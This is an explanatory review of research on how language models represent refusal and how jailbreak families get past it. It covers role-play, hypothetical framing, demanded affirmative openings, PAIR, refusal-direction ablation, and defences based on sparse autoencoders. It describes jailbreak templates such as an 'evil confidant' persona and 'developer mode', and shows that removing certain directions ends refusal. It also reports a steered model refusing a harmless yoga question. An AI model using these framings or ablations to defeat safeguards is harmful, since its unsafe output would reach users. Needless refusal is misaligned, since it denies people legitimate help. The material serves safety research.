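# Role-play, hypothetical framing and other sub-features of refusal in language models, and their relation to jailbreak families

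## What are jailbreak families, refusal directions and sub-features?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before releasing a model as a chat assistant, a company normally gives it safety training, which teaches it to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce written example refusals. Another is preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. A typical refusal contains an apology and a sentence on why the assistant cannot help.

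A jailbreak is a prompt, written by a person or found by automated search, that is meant to get an answer the model would normally refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, first plainly and then under various disguises. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% across eleven attacks, and role-play and template attacks were among the most effective.

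The benchmark separates the hazard (the kind of harm at stake) from the attack (the method meant to get the request past the safeguards). Any attack can be used with any hazard. Research on model internals needs a similar split between a prompt's goal (what it asks for) and its framing (the persona, story or purpose that surrounds the request).

### The main families

A jailbreak family is a group of attacks that use the same kind of disguise or search. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort mostly human-written attacks into seven families by mechanism. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, use twelve narrower ones, several of which come from automated search. With some merging, the two schemes give eight broad types:

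- Persona and role-play attacks tell the model to speak as some character, often a criminal, an amoral expert or an AI without rules.
- Hypothetical and fictional settings put the request inside a story, a game or a thought experiment, so that the harmful content looks like part of the plot.
- A demanded affirmative opening obliges the model to start with a phrase of agreement, and the attacker relies on its tendency to continue coherently from there.
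- Persuasion turns on the model the pressure that people use on each other, such as appeals to authority, emotion or urgency.
- Rewriting and nesting change the wording but keep the goal, or bury the request inside another task such as completing a piece of code.
- Encoding and translation put the request into a cipher, an unusual script or a language that safety training rarely covers.
- Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, mostly meaningless to a human reader, that an algorithm selects because they make refusal less likely when they follow the request.
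- In automated refinement, a second language model rewrites the prompt again and again to find a version that works.

Some attacks fall outside this list, for instance those that escalate over many turns of conversation.

The families overlap considerably. A single prompt can assign a persona, set a story around it and demand an agreeable opening line. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack an Italian-English model, Minerva-7B, and labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand. Most conversations received more than one label, for a total of 2,296 labels across seven families. Role-play appeared in combination with other techniques 331 times.

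Papers also group jailbreaks differently. Giarrusso and colleagues put role-play and fictional framing in one family, whereas *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that monitor language models, lists persona and hypothetical framing as separate techniques. Maple and colleagues label each attack only by its dominant mechanism. This is sensible for counting attacks but riskier for studying a model's internals, because a signal that seems to track role-play may actually track the demanded opening that often comes with it.

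### Activations and directions

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates that list. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. Researchers call the running version the residual stream, because every layer adds its contribution to what is already there:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the activation entering layer $l$. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so a late token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. The MLP part, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's activation separately. In chat models, some fixed formatting tokens follow the user's text. These assistant-start tokens come just before the answer, so they are a natural place to look for signs of a coming refusal.

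A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. Much of this research assumes that a model represents at least some concepts as directions, so that the further an activation extends along the vector, the more strongly the concept is present. The simplest way to find a candidate is the difference in means. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, average the activations in each at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

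$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The second expression scales $r$ to length one. The projection of an activation on $\hat r$ then gives a score for how strongly the signal is present:

$$s = \hat r^{\top} x$$

Two interventions use the same vector. Steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of the direction to the activation, and ablation removes whatever component the activation has along it:

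$$x' = x + \alpha \hat r \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x) \quad \text{(ablation)}$$

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which gives the unit direction (1, 0). A new prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 2 along this direction. Ablation reduces the score to zero and leaves the other coordinate unchanged, giving (0, 1). Steering the original activation with $\alpha = 3$ gives (5, 1). Real activations have thousands of coordinates and a direction usually involves many of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

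The interventions matter because a score alone shows only a correlation. If removing the direction stops the model from refusing, there is reason to think that the model's computation depends on that direction. But Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, note that too small an intervention may change nothing, while too large a one can take activations outside their normal range and produce nonsense.

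Researchers in this field also use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to predict a label such as "harmful". Tehabsim and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on activations from 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use it. The researcher must also choose the label in advance.

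A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such label. It is a second network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned, and $\phi$ is a non-linear function. The SAE is trained to produce an accurate reconstruction $\hat x$ with few features active at a time. Each feature has its own direction in $W_d$, so the SAE yields a large dictionary of directions. The features are unlabelled, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

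### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the starting point for most later work. For each model, they compared mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave a candidate vector for every combination of layer and assistant-start token. They tested these candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusal when removed and best caused it when added, preferring vectors that changed little else.

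Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction at every layer and every token made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless instructions too. In one example, the steered Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because this method is crude, they also used a separate safety classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful.

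The paper also examines one jailbreak, an optimised suffix used on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This result comes from one suffix on one small model, and the paper does not present it as a full explanation.

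Arditi and colleagues give strong evidence that the vector controls refusal, since adding it and removing it both had the expected effect in every model they tried. It is much less clear what the vector represents. They call their paper an "existence proof" and grant that the vector could represent "harm" or "danger", or no easily named concept. They also caution that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

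Part of the difficulty comes from averaging. Subtracting two means combines all the average differences between the two sets in fixed proportions. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-number activation tracks harm, the second tracks an aggressive tone, and the difference in means is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. An activation of (4, 0), which is all harm, and one of (0, 3), which is all tone, both score 2.4 along this direction, so you can't distinguish them by score. A property equally common in both sets cancels out, so if neither set contains role-play, the vector will barely reflect role-play, even if the model represents it strongly.

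Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of single directions in general in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, writing that such a vector "aggregates all contributing signals". The alternative is to look for sub-features of refusal. A sub-feature is a smaller signal, distinct from the refusal direction, that responds to one property of a prompt and may raise or lower refusal. Pan and colleagues report candidate sub-features for hypothetical narrative and role-playing. Other work questions the single direction on different grounds. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work that reports cones of refusal-controlling directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for separate kinds of refusal.

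### Harm, framing and the decision to refuse

"The refusal signal" can refer to any of three things: recognising that a request is harmful, recognising how it is framed, or deciding to refuse it. "Recognising" and "deciding" are shorthand for patterns in activations and do not imply anything about what a model believes.

Harm and refusal are hard to separate with ordinary prompts, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The standard method for finding a refusal direction also varies in which of the two it uses to sort prompts. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. Both results are called refusal directions.

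The informative cases are those where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations for both kinds of case in three chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model accepted still resembled other harmful requests. At the last assistant-start token, they grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the assistant-start tokens cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, with smaller drops in Llama 2 and Qwen 2. This fits the idea that much of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

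Zhao and colleagues then took one difference-in-means direction from each place. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular ones. Either could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate alone could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. Steering a harmless prompt along the harm direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because a general push to decline would also favour "No", but the opposite effects are hard to explain with a single signal.

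A jailbreak can therefore succeed without hiding the harm from the model. Kumar and Ahuja cite an earlier study by Zou and colleagues in which models represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks but answered anyway. They conclude that harmfulness is only one of several internal concepts that determine refusal.

Framing could plausibly be another sub-feature of refusal. Pan and colleagues found that their smaller directions responded to features typical of particular jailbreak patterns, not to toxic content. A behavioural result from Maple and colleagues may also support this. Three of the five larger models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on the plain prompts. These models may have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, though Maple and colleagues also list failure to understand the disguised prompt, errors by the automated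 judge and genuine robustness as possible explanations.

Framing and harm can also occur separately. A child's request for a bedtime story in a pirate's voice uses a persona and a fictional setting but has no harmful goal, and people sometimes ask for help with a crime directly, without any such framing. A direction that responds to role-play should respond to the child's request too, so a high projection on it is not by itself evidence of an attack on the model.

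## How were directions for role-play and hypothetical framing found?

Pan and colleagues gave a chat model extra safety training, compared its activations before and after, and split the difference into components. They then worked out which words each component responded to. Because this approach does not start with role-play prompts and look for a matching direction, it can pick up signals that nobody thought to look for. It also means that "role-playing" and "hypothetical narrative" are interpretations, supported by less evidence than the components themselves.

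### The extra safety training

The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Pan and colleagues therefore measured what a further round of training adds. They used 2,600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The harmful ones came from StrongREJECT and AdvBench, two sets of requests that a model should refuse. They left some of these requests plain and disguised others with several families of jailbreaks: PAIR, which refines prompts automatically; GCG, which produces optimised suffixes; ReNeLLM, which rewrites and nests the request; Flip and CodeChameleon, which encode it; and GPTFuzz, which automatically generates and filters variations of jailbreak prompts.

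The harmless half came from OR-Bench, a collection for measuring how often models refuse acceptable requests, and the researchers added no jailbreak framing to these requests. Jailbreak framing therefore always came with a harmful goal, so a model could do well in training by learning to refuse the framing.

Pan and colleagues trained two main versions of the model. One used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with refusals marked as better for harmful prompts and helpful answers marked as better for harmless ones. The other used supervised fine-tuning. In the main text, they write that this second version learned to generate refusals, but in the appendix they describe its target output as the label "unsafe" for harmful prompts and "safe" for harmless ones. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the appendix is right, "refusal" in the supervised model is at least partly classification,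 which is different from declining to answer. This affects the main results, because the interventions on individual components used the supervised model. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that harm and refusal have separate directions, so it would be risky to assume that the difference between labelling a prompt and refusing it doesn't matter.

### From activation shifts to ranked components

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the activation at every layer, at the position of the first generated token, in the original model and in the trained one. They then looked for the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that best predicted the trained model's activation from the original:

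$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b$$

"Best" here means the smallest average squared error across the prompts. Subtracting the original activation gives the predicted change:

$$x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}} \approx (W - I)\,x_{\text{before}} + b$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves a vector as it is, so $W - I$ would be zero if training had changed nothing. The offset $b$ is the same for every prompt and can absorb any shift that all prompts share. $W - I$ then contains the part of the change that depends on the prompt. Pan and colleagues call the space spanned by these changes the safety residual space.

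To find the main directions in this space, they used singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W - I = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece measures how far the original activation extends along the unit vector $v_i$, multiplies that length by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and moves the activation by the resulting amount along $u_i$. If $\sigma_1$ is 3 and an activation extends 2 units along $v_1$, training moves it 6 units along $u_1$. The researchers ranked the pieces from largest singular value to smallest and studied the vectors $v_i$, which they call components. L14-C2, for example, is the second component at layer 14. The first component at each layer is the dominant direction, and the others are non-dominant.

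A component in this study is therefore a pattern in the original model's activations that training linked to a change. This can explain why the largest component responds mostly to harmful subjects, even though Pan and colleagues expect the residual space to leave out features the model already had, such as recognition of toxic content. The original model probably already represented those subjects, and training tied that representation more closely to refusal. Pan and colleagues treat the components as safety features because training moves activations along them, but strictly this is true of the vectors $u_i$, while they analyse the vectors $v_i$.

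### How well the components describe the change

A few large singular values would mean that training changed the activations in a few main ways. Pan and colleagues measure this with the effective rank, which is the smallest number of components that accounts for a chosen share $\tau$ of the total squared size:

$$k = \min\left\{ r : \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2} \ge \tau \right\}$$

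Suppose the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5. Their squares are 9, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 10.25. The first component accounts for 9/10.25, or about 88%, of the total. That meets an 80% threshold, but reaching 90% takes two components.

In the supervised model, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. In the DPO model, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that DPO's pairs of answers lead to more varied outputs. If the supervised model was choosing between two labels, that would also explain its return to 1, since the final layer would need to encode only one distinction.

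The researchers had only 2,600 training prompts to determine $W$, but each of its rows has 4,096 unknown entries, one for each coordinate of an activation in this model. Many different matrices would therefore fit the training activations equally well, and the definition does not specify which to use. The researchers checked their map on test prompts and called the error negligible. At layer 13, they report a mean squared error of 0.00018, against a mean squared shift of 6.0. But a mean squared error is normally an average over coordinates, while the squared length of a shift is a sum over them. If they followed this convention, the error has to be multiplied by 4,096 before the comparison, and the map misses about 12% of the squared shift at layer 13 and 24% at layer 19. It would still be a useful approximation, but a much rougher one than the reported figures suggest.

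Singular value decomposition also always returns perpendicular components, whether or not the model's own features are perpendicular. For example, training might attach equally strong changes to two cues, a persona and a demanded opening line, whose directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the two changes were perpendicular to each other, the decomposition would return roughly $(0.89, 0.45)$, halfway between the cues, and $(0.45, -0.89)$, which measures the difference between them. Neither component would be the persona or the opening line. Cues that often occur together in jailbreaks are the most likely to have overlapping directions, which makes the components hard to name. Perpendicular directions may also interact when the model processes them, which is why Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search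 separately for refusal directions that are functionally independent.

Some components may also have nothing to do with safety. Pan and colleagues assume that optimisation leaves out directions that do not contribute to the training objective, but a model can do equally well with or without such directions, so even a perfectly optimised model could contain them. They hypothesise that the main components contain safety-related directions, and test this by examining individual components. Their further statement that the residual space is the span of the features developed in safety training goes beyond this evidence.

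### What the dominant direction predicts

Pan and colleagues tested the dominant direction by projecting activations onto it and using the score to predict whether the model would comply or refuse. They compared it with a refusal direction of the kind found by Arditi and colleagues. Both predicted refusal accurately in later layers, but the refusal direction did better in early layers. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the refusal direction picking up subtle early signs of harm.

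They then chose the best predictor of refusal from the first 100 components at each layer. Its accuracy came closer to that of the refusal direction in the early layers, even though the two were nearly perpendicular. As a comparison, they decomposed the original model's activations directly and chose the best predictor from those components. That predictor failed, so trying many directions does not by itself explain the result.

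Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ordinary refusal direction combines several signals. The result shows that more than one direction carries information about refusal, but not that the refusal direction is made up of the components they found. An equal mixture of four perpendicular components would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, whereas the reported similarities were close to zero. The refusal direction could still combine many components that each contribute a little, but that would be less tidy than a few readable ones.

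### Tracing a component back to words

A component is a list of 4,096 numbers, which don't by themselves show what it responds to. A common way to interpret such a vector is the logit lens, which compares it with the output vectors for the words in the model's vocabulary. This shows which words the vector would favour if the model used it to choose the next token. Pan and colleagues argue that the logit lens suits their components poorly, since a direction in the middle of the network may not resemble any word's output vector. They also want to know which words in the prompt activate a component, which the logit lens doesn't show.

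They instead adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a network's output and assigns each input a share of it according to its contribution. The shares always add up to the same total. Suppose a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. Its output is 4, with $a$ contributing 6 and $b$ contributing −2. A negative share means the input reduced the result. Repeating the calculation through every layer gives each token in the prompt a share.

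In their version, partial layer-wise relevance propagation, the starting point is the part of an activation that lies along one or more chosen directions $v$, instead of the network's final output:

$$R \propto \sum_{v} (v^{\top} x)^2$$

The calculation can run back to the prompt to show which words were most responsible for activating a component, or back to an earlier layer to show how much each component there contributed to a later one. The researchers used the second option to estimate how the layer-14 components affect the dominant direction at layer 25, which they treat as the model's refusal signal.

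The method is still an approximation. It divides credit consistently, but a network with many non-linear steps allows more than one reasonable division. A high score only identifies a word or component worth testing.

### What the layer-14 components responded to

Pan and colleagues display their main results on one prompt they wrote by hand. It gives the model the persona of an experimental version of ChatGPT with no obligation to follow safety policy, sets up a fictional study as the hypothetical setting, asks for an analysis of how online communities promote divisive ideologies, and demands a cheerful, affirmative opening line. The published version also lists the words with the highest average relevance across the test prompts, with labels written by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

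| Component | Most relevant words in the handwritten prompt | GPT-4o's label, from the test prompts | Relevance to the dominant direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 | "divisive", "ideologies", "PT", "not" | Harmful, illegal or sensitive topics | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Creative writing or storytelling | −0.108 |
| L14-C5 | The three pieces of "ChatGPT" | Chatbot interaction | 0.094 |
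| L14-C6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | Affirmative or helpful AI responses | 0.086 |

The harmful subject makes by far the largest contribution to the dominant direction. The mention of ChatGPT and the demand for a happy opening also add to it, so they make refusal more likely. The hypothetical tone has the opposite effect, with a contribution about a fifth as large as that of the harmful subject. Adding up all the framing in a prompt to get one "jailbreak score" would hide these opposing effects.

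Reading a positive share as "more refusal" assumes that the projection already lies on the refusing side. The method divides up a squared projection, so a positive share means only that a component made the projection larger, whichever way it points. For a harmful prompt that the trained model refuses, the projection presumably does lie on the refusing side. A mention of ChatGPT in a harmless prompt might have a different effect, so these values should not be treated as fixed weights.

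The word lists also overlap, so the same word can belong to patterns with different effects. "Imagine" is one of the top words for both L14-C2, which lowers refusal, and L14-C6, which raises it. Pan and colleagues report that L14-C6 becomes active when "Imagine" occurs together with the demanded opening, so it seems to respond to a combination of cues.

The comparison with the logit lens is fairly persuasive for the hypothetical component, L14-C2. The logit lens returned words such as "safety", "help" and "happy" for this component, which would not suggest a fictional setting. Ordinary relevance propagation on the whole layer-14 activation gave a mixture of "hypothetical", "divisive", "Imagine" and "promotes". Separating the components distinguished the framing from the subject, at least in this prompt.

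Across the test prompts, the storytelling label fits L14-C2 reasonably well. The top words include "fiction", "screenplay", "scene", "script" and "writer", although "dispute", "financial" and "shopping" fit less easily. The role-play label for L14-C5 has weaker support, because its top words are mostly pieces of "ChatGPT", punctuation and short function words. Pan and colleagues link the component to role-play because role-playing jailbreaks often mention ChatGPT by name. That is a reasonable guess about why training used the component, but it does not show that the component would respond to other personas, such as a pirate or a doctor, so "mentions of ChatGPT" would be a safer label.

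The test prompts are only limited evidence that the labels are accurate. They consist of 60 StrongREJECT requests kept out of training, each disguised with the jailbreak methods under study, and 480 harmless OR-Bench prompts. Since the requests were new but used familiar types of disguise, a label that holds across them still applies when the goal changes. Nobody tested the labels on unfamiliar personas or on harmless fiction. A language model also named the components from lists of words, which adds another source of error, and sparse autoencoder features have similar problems.

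Other components are harder to interpret as either framing or harm. GPT-4o labelled L14-C4 "Real-world Problems/Financial Hardship" from words such as "job", "bank" and "eviction". It labelled L14-C7 as the framing of harmful requests, from a list that mixes "academic" and "fiction" with "heroin", a question mark and the number 7. These components may each mix several features, as one would expect if the decomposition forced overlapping features into perpendicular components.

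### How the signals develop through the network

Pan and colleagues traced relevance between neighbouring layers and found that components in the early layers draw on several components from the layer before. In later layers, each component gets most of its relevance from its counterpart in the previous layer. For instance, the dominant direction at layer 20 draws mostly on the dominant direction at layer 19.

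The researchers' accuracy in predicting refusal stopped improving around layer 15, but the log-likelihood of their predictions kept rising, which means the predictions gave more and more probability to the correct outcome. They infer that the early and middle layers establish the safety-related distinctions and that later layers strengthen the result. They therefore focus on layer 14, where the components are still distinct but the outcome is already largely predictable. They report similar patterns at neighbouring layers.

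### What happened when the researchers removed directions

The strongest causal evidence concerns L14-C6, the component for prompts that demand a happy opening. PAIR prompts often set a harmful request in an imagined scenario and require the model to begin its reply with agreement, which matches the words that activate this component. When Pan and colleagues removed L14-C6 from the supervised model's activations during generation, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but could still refuse other kinds of attack. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25, by contrast, ended refusal altogether.

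They also removed L14-C3, which GPT-4o associated with explicit and hateful media, and L14-C4. Removing either one changed the model's behaviour, but neither removal affected one attack in particular. This suggests that removing an arbitrary component from layer 14 would not produce the result seen with PAIR. A demanded opening is supposed to push the model towards agreement, but after this training it had become one of the cues that allowed the model to refuse.

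To check for wider damage, the researchers measured perplexity on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better. A value of 7 is equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Removing L14-C6 raised perplexity from 6.59 to 7.32, or about 11%. Before the extra training, the model scored 7.10. So the intervention did not badly damage the model's general ability, although an average over ordinary answers could miss more specific damage.

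Pan and colleagues do not report removing either L14-C2, the hypothetical component, or L14-C5, the supposed role-play component, on its own. The evidence for both consists of word lists and relevance scores. The intervention on L14-C6 makes it more plausible that the other components also have specific effects, but does not show what those effects are.

The researchers also tried suppressing most of the non-dominant components together. To preserve refusal of plain harmful requests, they kept the components whose projections had a correlation above 0.7 with the harmfulness of the prompts. The refusal rate fell from 96.7% to 14.4% for jailbreak prompts, from 100% to 80% for plain harmful requests, and from 10% to zero for harmless prompts. Refusal of jailbreak prompts therefore depends much more on the suppressed components than refusal of plain harmful requests does.

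However, this intervention was very broad. It covered all 4,096 directions before layer 10 and all but about two per layer after layer 15. Removing every direction completely would erase the activation, but perplexity rose only to 7.23, so the suppression must have been partial or otherwise limited. Even so, it cannot show which components were responsible. Although refusal fell, the suppression also moved projections on the dominant direction away from those of harmless prompts, so the model was not simply treating the jailbreaks as harmless. It may have stopped refusing because its activations had left their usual range. The reported distributions partly support this. In early layers, the projections after the intervention were clearly separate from those before it, and in later layers they varied much less.

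### Whether safety training learned surface cues

Pan and colleagues worry that the extra training taught the model spurious correlations, patterns that accompany harmful requests in the training data but do not make a request harmful. For example, many jailbreaks tell the model how to begin its reply, but a teacher could also ask for a reply that begins with a friendly phrase. They found that harmful prompts without the cues tied to refusal remained more effective after safety training than the other attacks they tested.

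This worry is plausible because jailbreak framing appeared in the data only around harmful goals. The result for hypothetical tone is a partial exception. If training had only taught the model to refuse whatever accompanied harmful prompts, a fictional setting should have raised refusal too. Perhaps the original model's greater willingness to help with fiction survived the training, or perhaps the negative score partly reflects how the decomposition divided overlapping cues. Adding harmless role-play and fiction to the training data and checking whether the components change would be the most helpful test, but the study does not include it.

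Other research suggests that narrow data can produce this kind of result. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting and Structural Disruptions* found that safety data was much more repetitive than general instruction data, with a two-token sequence diversity of about 0.048 compared with 0.205. As the share of safety examples in training rose from zero to 40%, variation in the activations became concentrated in fewer components, and false refusals rose from 63% to 84%. A low effective rank may therefore reflect the uniformity of the training prompts as much as how a model represents safety.

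Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found more generally that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after training. They suspect that overfitting causes these traces, and found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data largely removed them. If this applies to safety training, some of the components found at layer 14 could be traces of a particular collection of jailbreaks. Those components would still affect the trained model, but there would be little reason to expect them in another model.

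The size of the surface-cue effect is hard to judge because Pan and colleagues report attack results on two different measures, the share of prompts that pass and the StrongREJECT score, which rates how harmful the answers are. After training, prompts without the usual cues were more effective than the other attacks on both measures, but how effective they remained differs greatly between the two. With 80 training examples per attack, these prompts had a pass rate of 0.42 and a StrongREJECT score of 0.163.

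Before the model had trained on any examples of the attacks, Flip had a pass rate of 0.78 but a StrongREJECT score of zero. The researchers note that the model understood Flip's scrambled text poorly, so it may have accepted the prompts without producing anything harmful. GPTFuzz's results at the same stage are harder to explain, with a pass rate of 0.02 and an average score of 0.331. If only 2% of prompts got through and refusals scored zero, the average could not exceed 0.02. The main text also gives an average StrongREJECT score of 0.65 across jailbreaks before training, but a simple average of the eight attacks listed in the appendix is about 0.38. The ranking after training looks more dependable than the individual percentages.

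### Whether the named directions appear elsewhere

Pan and colleagues repeated the DPO training on two smaller or differently designed models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct. Both became safer in broadly the same way, but they were worse than Llama 3.1 8B at recognising unfamiliar harmful prompts. This is evidence that the training has similar effects in other models, but the word-level labels for role-play and hypothetical framing come only from Llama 3.1 8B. To replicate those labels, a study would need to show that another model, preferably trained on different jailbreaks, develops components that respond to the same framings and affect refusal in the same direction. No known study has done this.

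The closest independent test is *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which cites Pan and colleagues but addresses the broader question of whether parts of a model's weights and activations handle safety separately from general ability. The paper found that the subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and that prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. It concludes that safety is highly entangled with what the model learns in general.

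This does not directly contradict the layer-14 results, but it does count against treating the components as dedicated safety features. A component can affect refusal of PAIR prompts and also take part in ordinary tasks, which would fit with the rise in perplexity after removing L14-C6. A direction for fictional settings is probably useful whenever someone asks for a story, and safety training may only have changed how much that direction affects refusal.

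## How do sparse features get their labels, and can the labels be trusted?

SAE features come without names, so researchers have to work out which ones matter for refusal and then what to call them. SAE studies of jailbreaks have found features that affect refusal, but their labels are often vague, missing or apparently unrelated to safety.

### From an activation to a label

A common procedure starts with a request that the model refused and a jailbroken version of it. The researcher runs both through the model and uses the SAE to turn the activations at one layer into a list of feature strengths for each. Suppose three features have strengths (4, 0, 2) on the refused request and (1, 3, 2) on the jailbroken one. The first got weaker, the second appeared and the third stayed the same. If the first two behave this way across many pairs, they are probably related to the attack.

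To label a feature, someone usually runs a large, general collection of documents through the model and finds the passages where the feature is strongest. A person, or more often a language model, then describes what those passages have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts automatic descriptions like these for many open SAEs. Each description is based only on the strongest passages, which may include no jailbreaks. If a feature reaches a strength of 60 on concert reviews and 11 on harmful requests, the description will probably be about music.

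Labels can also come from contrasting two sets of prompts, but such a label describes how the researcher sorted them. Any other difference between the sets, such as length or tone, could produce the same feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ranks SAE features by how much more often they fire on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. Leaving out successful jailbreaks and needless refusals makes the contrast cleaner, but the ranking can't separate harm from refusal. With labels based on word relevance, like those of Pan and colleagues, a frequent word such as "ChatGPT" can be mistaken for role-play in general.

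A feature can also distinguish refusals from other answers without causing them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a refusal direction into SAE features for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. A hedging feature separated refusals from wrong answers best. But the causal effect came through the first token of a refusal, and only the fourth-ranked feature produces that token.

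### Features that weaken inside a jailbreak

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used paired prompts to build a defence. They set aside half of 808 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and AdvBench for testing. They put the other half into five fixed jailbreak templates, which gave 2,020 training pairs. Two templates assign a persona (an amoral Machiavellian adviser and an "evil confidant"), two invoke a made-up "developer mode", and one asks for a Wikipedia article.

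Each template contains the original request word for word, so the researchers could compare the same tokens with and without the template around them. For pair $i$, whose request has $T$ tokens, they calculated

$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t^{\,\text{plain}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t^{\,\text{jailbreak}}$$

where $f_t$ is the list of feature strengths at token $t$. They dropped features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since those probably reflect the format of the templates. They then kept features whose changes leaned consistently in one direction, using a statistical test with a correction for the number of features tested. Finally, they ranked the survivors by the size of the median change divided by its spread.

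This comparison leaves out the template's own words, so it would miss a feature that fires only on "you are an evil confidant". That makes it a poor way to look for a role-play feature. It is better suited to finding how the template changes the model's representation of the request. The researchers also used only prompts, without checking whether the model complied, so the selected features are associated with being inside a jailbreak template and not necessarily with a successful attack.

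The defence adds the average difference back for the selected features, which moves them towards their usual level on the plain request. Assogba and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used the five training templates, one new template, six methods that rewrite the request, and PAIR. They scored safety as 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, and measured general ability through knowledge questions, instruction following and fluency.

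The SAE defence raised safety on the twelve attacks other than PAIR from 67.5 to 74.1 in Llama and from 53.3 to 70.4 in Qwen, with none of the three ability measures allowed to fall by more than ten points. Steering the ordinary activations in the same way gave 67.4 and 57.3. For Gemma 2 9B, the two methods scored almost the same, at 70.5 and 70.1. The SAE defence also helped against rewritten requests, although the researchers had selected the features using only templates. Against PAIR, it raised Llama's score from 17.3 to 32.0, compared with 18.3 for ordinary steering.

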